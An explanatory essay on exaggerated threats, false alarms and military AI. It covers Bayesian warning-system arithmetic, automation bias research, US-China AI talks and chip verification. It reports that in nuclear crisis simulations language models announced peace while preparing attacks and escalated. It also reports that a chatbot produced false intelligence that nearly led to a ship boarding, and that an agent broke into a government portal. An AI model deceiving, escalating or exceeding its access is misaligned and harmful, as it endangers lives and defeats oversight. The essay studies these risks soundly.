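Petrov's doubts also made statistical sense. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

Suppose an attack happens on 1 day in 100,000, the warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, the system should produce about 1 real alarm and 100 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 1 percent. Nearly all the alarms are false, even though the system is rarely wrong, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

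| What changes in the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The system detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
| Attacks become 100 times more likely | 50% |
| A second, independent system with the same error rates also gives an alarm | 91% |

A second system helps a great deal, but only if its mistakes have different causes from the first's. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alarm from a satellite but not from a ground radar. If the satellite gives an alarm and an equally reliable radar shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000.

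Petrov was also right to treat the small number of missiles, five, as good evidence of a false alarm. If 1 percent of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms would show so few, the chance that the alarm was real falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

An exaggerated fear of attack makes false alarms more convincing. If the true chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, a government may believe it is 1 in 1,000. It could then think an alarm has a 50 percent chance of being real when the right figure is 1 percent. Soviet leaders may have overestimated the risk in this way in 1983, when the KGB's reports and its computer model alarmed them.

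### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it.

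The mistake began with an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees America's special forces. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of CNN's account, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the finding look like ordinary analysis.

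The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

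The whole account rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a news agency's. By early December, officials appeared to have neither confirmed nor denied the account.

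One source said that the report "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and China was furious but did not fight. But China's armed forces are far stronger now, and a boarding by armed troops at sea in wartime is more likely to lead to shooting than an inspection in a port.

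Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot flags 90 percent of those ships but also 1 percent of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, less than 1 percent of the ships it flags will be carrying nuclear components. A flag is more likely to be correct if an analyst already has good reason to suspect that ship, and less likely if analysts use chatbots to search thousands of manifests because asking takes almost no effort.

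Curveball's claims about Iraqi laboratories also gained credibility as they moved through official channels, but many people handled them and some had doubts. In the ship incident, one analyst using a chatbot apparently did most of the work, so fewer people had a chance to object before the report went out.

The US military has strong reasons to use AI despite such mistakes. Before 2026, twenty soldiers using Maven, a system that helps find targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials also say that the United States must not fall behind in military AI in case it has to fight China. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Fear of losing an AI race to China is therefore speeding up the adoption of tools that can produce false alarms about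 China. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output.

### Trusting machines too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to follow its bad advice or to miss a problem because it did not alert them. Horowitz describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid overlooked events it had missed, and followed its recommendations when their training and other, perfectly accurate indicators contradicted them.

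During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. This was partly because its automated tracking and identification failed and its crews were used to relying on the automatic settings.

Making a machine more accurate can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose one system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, so its operators stay alert and catch 90 percent of its mistakes. Another is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, but its operators have come to trust it and catch just 10 percent of its mistakes. Uncaught mistakes then make up 0.5 percent of cases with the first system and 0.9 percent with the second, more accurate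 one.

People also reject correct information from machines, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, dismissed this and treated it as a threat.

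Horowitz expects armed forces to trust each new use of AI too much at first, then too little after disappointments and accidents, and finally to calibrate their trust so that it roughly matches performance. The Union Army's leading generals showed too little trust in new weapons during the American Civil War, when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, although the newer types already worked well.

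Horowitz thinks AI endangers strategic stability most in the first stage. Governments may trust unreliable software to detect an attack, or take more risks in a crisis because they overrate what AI surveillance can show them. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust in AI for missile warning might be safer than the right amount, because it guards against automation bias.

These stages are only a rough guide. Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype, and that an accident can push users back towards distrust. AI also changes unusually fast, so an operator who has spent a year learning where one model goes wrong may trust its replacement too much on some tasks and too little on others.

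### Whether knowing about AI helps

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's knowledge and experience of AI affect their reliance on it. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten attempts, each with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

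In most rounds, the participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether its advice would be right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people who know more understand its limits. The rates understate how often people deferred to the AI when it disagreed with them. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted people's first answers only about half the time. If few people changed an answer the AI agreed with, a rate of 25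 percent means that they deferred in roughly half of the disagreements.

Changing an answer can be reasonable. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right out of five, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to an adviser. The results for the most knowledgeable participants rest on only 25 people, who answered both of the quiz questions about AI correctly. They may also differ from the other participants in ways that the researchers did not measure.

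In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers: 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, and 6.5 percent and 11.6 percent. In both, cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as the public.

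The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human or AI. The comparison group responded about equally to well-tested and untested advisers.

This suggests that military training can reduce automation bias, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the comparison group, so they needed advice less. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Identifying a drawing of an aircraft for a few bonus marks in a course is also weak evidence of how an officer would treat a missile warning.

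### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises a government in a crisis might misread the other side. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

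Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident or an unauthorised act. It disclosed the change only to that model and showed the rival model the escalation without explanation.

In one passage that Payne quotes, a model wrote that the mismatch between its rival's signals and actions suggested "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control" and that it should assume deception. It did not mention the possibility of an accident, although the game included accidents. Jervis argued that governments make a similar mistake when they see a rival's uncoordinated actions as parts of a plan. But one passage from a record of about 780,000 words is weak evidence, and the suspicion may have been correct, since the models often announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

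No model gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and when both sides found each other's threats believable, the conflict sped up. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but three quarters of those with a deadline. One model that seemed passive without a deadline became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a fixed date. A government that tested such a model only in scenarios without deadlines would misjudge how it behaves under pressure.

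In an earlier study cited by Payne, Rivera and colleagues (2024) also found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts. The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

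These simulations can't show how likely a real war is. Nothing was at stake for the models, and each of Payne's games ended with a winner, whereas a real nuclear crisis may end best when neither side wins. Real leaders have also made moves that the models never made, as when Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962. Developers have since replaced the models used in the studies, and each of Payne's models played only a dozen games against the others, too few to measure its success rate precisely.

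Simulations are more useful for examining a particular model before anyone relies on its advice. A defence ministry could run the model through thousands of crises, include accidents in half of them and count how often it mistook an accident for an attack, a test the ministry could not run on a president. The ministry would still have to find out how much its officials defer to the model, because a model that recommends escalation does less harm if people routinely question it.

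### When the information is accurate

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without giving anyone false information. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify ordinary weaknesses in their judgement. They imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official suspects that the other side is preparing to attack. A country might also move its launchers because it fears an attack, so the official could draw a false conclusion from a correct detection.

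They support their argument with an experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults, described in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read about a ground war between the United States and Iran. The United States could win it, but a nuclear strike on a large city would end it sooner and without further American deaths. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

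The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people, fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one strike or the other rose to 40 percent. The smaller strike apparently looked moderate by comparison. Software that lists options for a president could therefore influence the decision by including an extreme option, even if everything in the list is true.

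This experiment did not involve AI. It reveals a human weakness that AI might make worse, but human advisers were drawing up lists of options for presidents long before AI. Survey respondents also do not have to live with having ordered a nuclear strike. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that more accurate intelligence alone would make leaders more careful.

Hostile governments and other groups can also use AI to fake evidence. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, has warned that people with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, August 2026). Fake images could make a harmless exercise look like preparations for war. A government that has seen many fakes may also dismiss a genuine picture of an army gathering on its border.

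### Using AI to expose false alarms

The fear of AI in nuclear decisions could itself be exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes how this fear has spread from universities to the United Nations and US-China summits. The fear was also one reason the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave in 2026 for moving its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever.

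AI might help prevent a false alarm from leading to war. Suppose an alarm from a warning system has a 1 percent chance of being real, as in the first example. A separate AI system then checks the alarm. It rejects 90 percent of false alarms and 1 percent of real ones. If it rejects this alarm, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 9,000. If it does not, the chance rises to only about 9 percent, so the officer on duty still has good reason to doubt the alarm.

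Engineers could not train such a system on real nuclear attacks. But they have many real examples of events that are not attacks, because sunlight reflects off clouds every day and countries often test missiles and launch satellites. The danger is that a real attack might look like one of these events, especially if the attacker designed it to.

The calculation also assumes that the two systems make different mistakes. If both use the same satellite images, the same patch of sunlight may cause the same error in both, and their agreement will give the officer false confidence. A second chatbot might have found the error in the report on the Chinese ship by comparing the report with the manifest, but it could have repeated the error if it ran on the same model. The officials who stopped the boarding went back to the original intelligence.

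Even the good filter in this example would reject 1 percent of real warnings. If an attack came on 1 day in 100,000, the filter would reject a real warning about once in 27,000 years, while removing about one false alarm every three years. On those odds, the filter looks well worth using. But a government that put the chance of attack 100 times too high would expect the filter to miss a real attack about once every 270 years, and might decide to accept the false alarms instead of using it.

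## Acting on uncertain warnings and correcting false ones

A government usually has to respond to a warning before it knows whether the warning is true. Many officials argue that overestimating a threat is safer, because an unnecessary precaution wastes money while a missed attack kills people. That argument holds for some precautions but not others.

Suppose a threat would cause a loss of 1,000, and a precaution costing 20 would halve that loss. If *p* is the probability of the threat, the precaution saves 500*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 4 percent. An official who thinks the threat is 15 percent likely when the evidence supports only 5 percent will still make the right choice, because both estimates are above 4 percent.

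If the precaution also alarms a rival, adding a 3 percent chance of provoking a conflict with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss rises from 20 to 50 and the threshold rises from 4 to 10 percent. The same official will now accept an expected loss of 50 to prevent an expected loss of 25.

| What the precaution does, besides halving the loss | It pays if the threat is more likely than |
|---|---|
| Costs 20 and saves 15 by preventing ordinary breakdowns | 1% |
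| Costs 20 | 4% |
| Costs 20 and adds a 3% chance of provoking a loss of 1,000 | 10% |
| Costs 20 and adds a 10% chance of provoking a loss of 1,000 | 24% |

Politicians, like intelligence agencies, may act at lower odds than these because they usually get more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Rosenberg notes an exception from 2012, when President Obama mocked his opponent Mitt Romney for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. Romney suffered for it, largely because he seemed to be underrating terrorism. A rival's response may also take years, and by then other people are in office.

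### Precautions that alarm nobody

Stronger shelters for equipment, backup copies of data and spare command links make an attack less damaging without making the rival's weapons more vulnerable. Many also help with storms, accidents and software faults, so the money is not wasted if the threat proves imaginary. Ellison and colleagues contrast protecting one's ability to retaliate with "damage limitation", which means destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or shooting them down afterwards. Damage limitation aims to save lives, but it threatens the rival's ability to retaliate.

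How threatening a measure looks to a rival depends on what else the state has. In the 1970s, some Americans thought that Soviet bomb shelters, which cannot hurt anyone, showed that Moscow was preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. Shelters would have given them less reason to worry in a country without thousands of warheads.

Governments can sometimes reduce alarm by explaining what a weapon is for. Ellison and colleagues want European countries to do this with hypersonic missiles. Russia's arsenal is far too large for Europeans to destroy in a first strike, but European missile tests could look like preparations for one. A suspicious rival may ignore an explanation because it is so easy to give. Limits that the rival can check, such as a small number of launchers or bases too far away for a surprise attack, should be more convincing.

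### When nobody can estimate the odds

The calculation above needs a probability, and there may be no good way to estimate one for emerging technologies. Ellison and colleagues point to uncertainty about the technology itself, how governments will use it and how others will perceive that use.

One way to choose without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much more a government loses than it would have lost with the best choice. In the example, a government that skips the harmless precaution and is then attacked loses 480 more than it had to. One that takes the precaution needlessly loses 20 more, so under this rule it should take the precaution. But if the precaution could provoke a war over a threat that never existed, the largest regret from taking it is 1,020, and under the same rule the government should do nothing. "Prepare for the worst" is therefore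 poor advice on its own, because the worst outcome may come from overreacting.

People who cannot agree on one figure can often agree on a range. If they think the threat is between 5 and 30 percent likely, the harmless precaution is worth taking at every point in that range, but the one with a 3 percent chance of provoking a conflict may not be. It would make sense to start with the harmless precaution and look for better evidence before doing anything else.

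Better evidence can be worth more than the precaution costs. If the threat has a 12 percent chance of being real, the expected loss is 110 with the provocative precaution and 120 without it. A government that could first find out for certain would take the precaution only if the threat was real, which would reduce its expected loss to 66. It should therefore be willing to accept up to 44 in added losses to get that information, provided it would still have time to act.

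Governments also need to be able to stop a programme when the evidence changes. A witness from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, urged senators to ask whether plans for dealing with a new technology could easily be adapted, and whether anyone would know when to adapt them. Before anyone's job depends on a missile programme, a government could set a date to review it and list the findings that would end it.

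Leaders who have stirred up fear may find it hard to back down even when they know better. President Truman won support for aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 by describing a worldwide communist danger. According to Rosenberg, Republicans then used the same argument to demand aid for the Nationalists in China's civil war. Truman approved the aid in 1948, although he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole".

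### Photographs and inspections

Satellite photographs helped settle the argument over the missile gap. In their 1972 arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. People outside government can now do some of this monitoring. In 2021, American researchers using commercial images found two large fields of new missile silos in western China, though the images could not show how many silos would hold missiles.

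Photographs are much less useful for judging what a system can do, as at Tallinn, or what is happening inside a building, but inspectors can go inside. In 1998 American intelligence officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant in a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels poorly suited to either. The visit corrected a false alarm but cleared only one site, and around that time North Korea was pursuing another route to the bomb, enriched uranium. International inspectors had also visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s without discovering its secret weapons programme.

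Inspectors can deter cheating without visiting every site. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If a state cheated at 5 of 100 declared sites, and inspectors chose 18 of the 100 at random, they would have about a 64 percent chance of visiting at least one of the five in a year and about an 87 percent chance over two years. These odds apply only to declared sites, because inspectors can't choose a site that isn't on the list.

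Even good inspections do not help if governments ignore the findings. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, made more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

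### Dissent and the Team B exercise

Agencies can also correct themselves by recording disagreement. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that it did not see a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was right. But the Air Force's dissents on Soviet missiles in 1960 and 1961 were further from the truth than the main estimates. A recorded dissent shows readers that the evidence allows another interpretation, but they still have to judge the reasons for it. Dissents can also go unread. Only a handful of members of Congress reportedly read the full Iraq estimate before voting on the war.

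In 1976 the CIA tried a more ambitious method, under pressure from a board that advised President Ford on intelligence. It gave outside experts the same secret evidence that its own analysts used and asked them to write competing assessments of the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter's finding that American officials had underestimated the Soviet build-up had helped create demand for this exercise. Three panels studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and objectives. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Most of its members already believed that the CIA was underestimating Moscow.

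Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and of counting weapons while neglecting Soviet aims. These were fair points to raise, and Soviet officers did plan to fight a nuclear war if one came. But Team B's claims about particular weapons were often badly wrong. It expected about 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was about 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that such a system might already be in service. Team B treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful secrecy, as American analysts later did with Iraq's mobile laboratories.

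According to most later accounts, the Team B exercise made American estimates worse. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 1978 that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one part of expert opinion. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own record and found that its main estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. The CIA's forecasts were already too high, and Team B had pushed for higher ones. Leaks about Team B's findings also strengthened the campaign for more military spending, and several of its members later joined the Reagan administration.

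Nobody set up a panel to argue that the estimates were too high. Defenders of Team B can argue that the CIA needed a challenge and that its analysts would have dismissed a milder one, but that does not explain the missing panel. A fairer exercise would have included one, chosen its members partly for their past accuracy, and made everyone write down predictions that others could check.

### Scored forecasts and technical tests

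The Brier score is a common way to grade such predictions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all predictions, so lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives ten threats an 80 percent chance each, and two of them appear. The analyst's score is 0.52. Giving each threat a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.16. After a few dozen predictions, it is hard to mistake an analyst who habitually exaggerates threats for one who is only being careful.

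Checking forecasts against outcomes appears to work for ordinary questions. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, if anything slightly underconfident. Training and teamwork also made volunteer forecasters more accurate in tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011.

Most of these forecasts were about events within months or about a year, and many of the events were of a familiar kind. Scores help much less with rare catastrophes. If one forecaster gives nuclear war a 1 percent chance each year and another gives it 0.1 percent, a decade without nuclear war is almost no evidence about which of them is right. Agencies can partly get around this problem by asking forecasters about earlier steps, such as whether a rival will test a weapon or field more than 50 of them by a certain date.

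Technical tests can settle narrower disputes. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said, based on readings from distant seismometers, that the Soviet Union had probably broken a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the old, hard rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than through the rock beneath the American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size. Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for a tenfold increase in explosive yield. An uncorrected magnitude difference of 0.35 between the two sites would therefore make a Soviet test look nearly three times its true size.

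American analysts had corrected for only part of the difference. In 1986, scientists from a private American environmental group worked with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk. In 1988, each government measured an explosion at the other's test site. By then, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The correction worked because the dispute was about a physical quantity and each government let the other's instruments in.

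### Why states hide both weakness and strength

Governments often refuse such access even when they are telling the truth. A weak state hides its weakness because an enemy might take advantage of it, as Saddam Hussein feared Iran would. A state may also hide a strength that it would lose by revealing. If a navy proved that it could track a rival's submarines, the rival would change them. A government that revealed a hidden point of access to an enemy's network would lose that access within days.

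A state that has nothing and a state with a secret advantage may both refuse to answer, so silence is hard to interpret. Openness can also put a state in danger. Inspectors who count its mobile launchers may learn where they are hidden, and a rival could use that information in an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that a main reason arms control is rare is that monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals too much.

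Artificial intelligence makes this problem harder. Horowitz warns that sharing information about accidents could help a rival make its own AI more reliable, and so more effective in war. He would prefer to share methods that improve safety without improving capability, such as the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

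### Agreements on military AI

Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to make accidental war less likely, usually without binding limits on their weapons. Horowitz lists four common kinds: exchanging information, allowing inspectors or observers, agreeing on rules for military operations, and limiting forces' readiness.

The broadest agreement on AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed it, by Horowitz's count, but China and Russia have not. It calls for thorough testing, training to help people avoid automation bias, and ways to switch off systems that do not behave as intended. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other countries endorsed the declaration. The declaration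 is not binding, and nobody checks compliance. It did not prevent the US military's false report about the Chinese ship.

An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems is still a proposal. Horowitz judges that the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, on which it is modeled, reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The 1972 agreement also could not stop deliberate clashes, as when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. An AI version would be harder to operate, because nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is. If a drone strays across a border, its owner may have trouble proving that the software failed. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, but it would still be useful if it established whom to call.

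The United States and China made more progress in talks on AI and military crises in 2026 than in the two years before. They held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no public follow-up until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. The new talks began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss avoiding miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on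 dialogues at different levels* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this works yet. 陈 (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for Chinese state television, quotes Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, as saying he understood that the incident channel was already running by early October. But EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, reports that public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. They will not slow either country's work on AI, and Lonergan thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures than as arms control.

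A channel can carry a warning only after someone has noticed the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was collecting health data broke into an Australian government portal. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to the same Chinese report. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network, China might discover the intrusion weeks before the company did, and would have to guess whether it was an attack. Chinese officials could still use the channel to ask, but the Americans might only be able to say that they were checking, and the Chinese would have to believe them.

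On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers more than their countries' 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. However, neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would not have prevented the preparations to board the Chinese ship, since humans were involved at every step and believed the report.

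Talks may still reduce exaggeration by giving each side better information about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who hear that argument have a reason to say less in the talks.

### Checking what AI writes

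Governments don't need a rival's consent to check intelligence that AI has helped to write. Since 2007, American intelligence agencies have had common standards that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. These standards would help with AI only if readers knew which passages a machine had written and could trace each claim to the original evidence. CNN found that safety procedures differ across military and intelligence organisations, which suggests that many readers could not do this.

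The most useful check is probably to go back to the original material, which is what stopped the boarding. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year contain a serious mistake. If reviewers catch a fifth of these mistakes by reading only the finished text and four fifths by checking the sources, then checking the sources reduces the number missed from 16 to 4. It also takes longer, so agencies might require it only for reports that could lead to the use of force.

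Nobody has published real figures like these for military intelligence. Agencies could collect them by adding known mistakes to practice reports and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test their staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

### Verifying claims about a rival's AI

Governments could check some claims about a rival's AI by monitoring the chips that train and run it. A modern AI chip, with its cooling and supporting equipment, needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so a project with a million chips uses about 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling systems and power lines of a project that size. A project with 10,000 chips uses about 15 megawatts and is easy to mistake for an ordinary factory or data centre.

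Seeing a data centre does not reveal whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. If 1 percent of a country's declared chips had worked on a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would not need a larger sample for a country with more chips.

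Secret chips would escape this check, just as undeclared sites escaped inspectors in Iraq. The equipment would also have to resist tampering by the government that owns the chips, without exposing that government's commercial and military secrets. Some of the technology exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for its customers that can estimate which country a chip is in. But as far as is publicly known, no government has agreed to let a rival monitor its chips, and nobody has tested the whole system against a state determined to cheat.

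Testing the models themselves is much further along. The British government has tested Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, without needing China's permission. A test gives better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot, because someone with better tools or more attempts may succeed where the testers failed. Testers also need access to the model. If a rival keeps a model secret, analysts would have to estimate its abilities from chips, electricity use and whatever their spies can learn.
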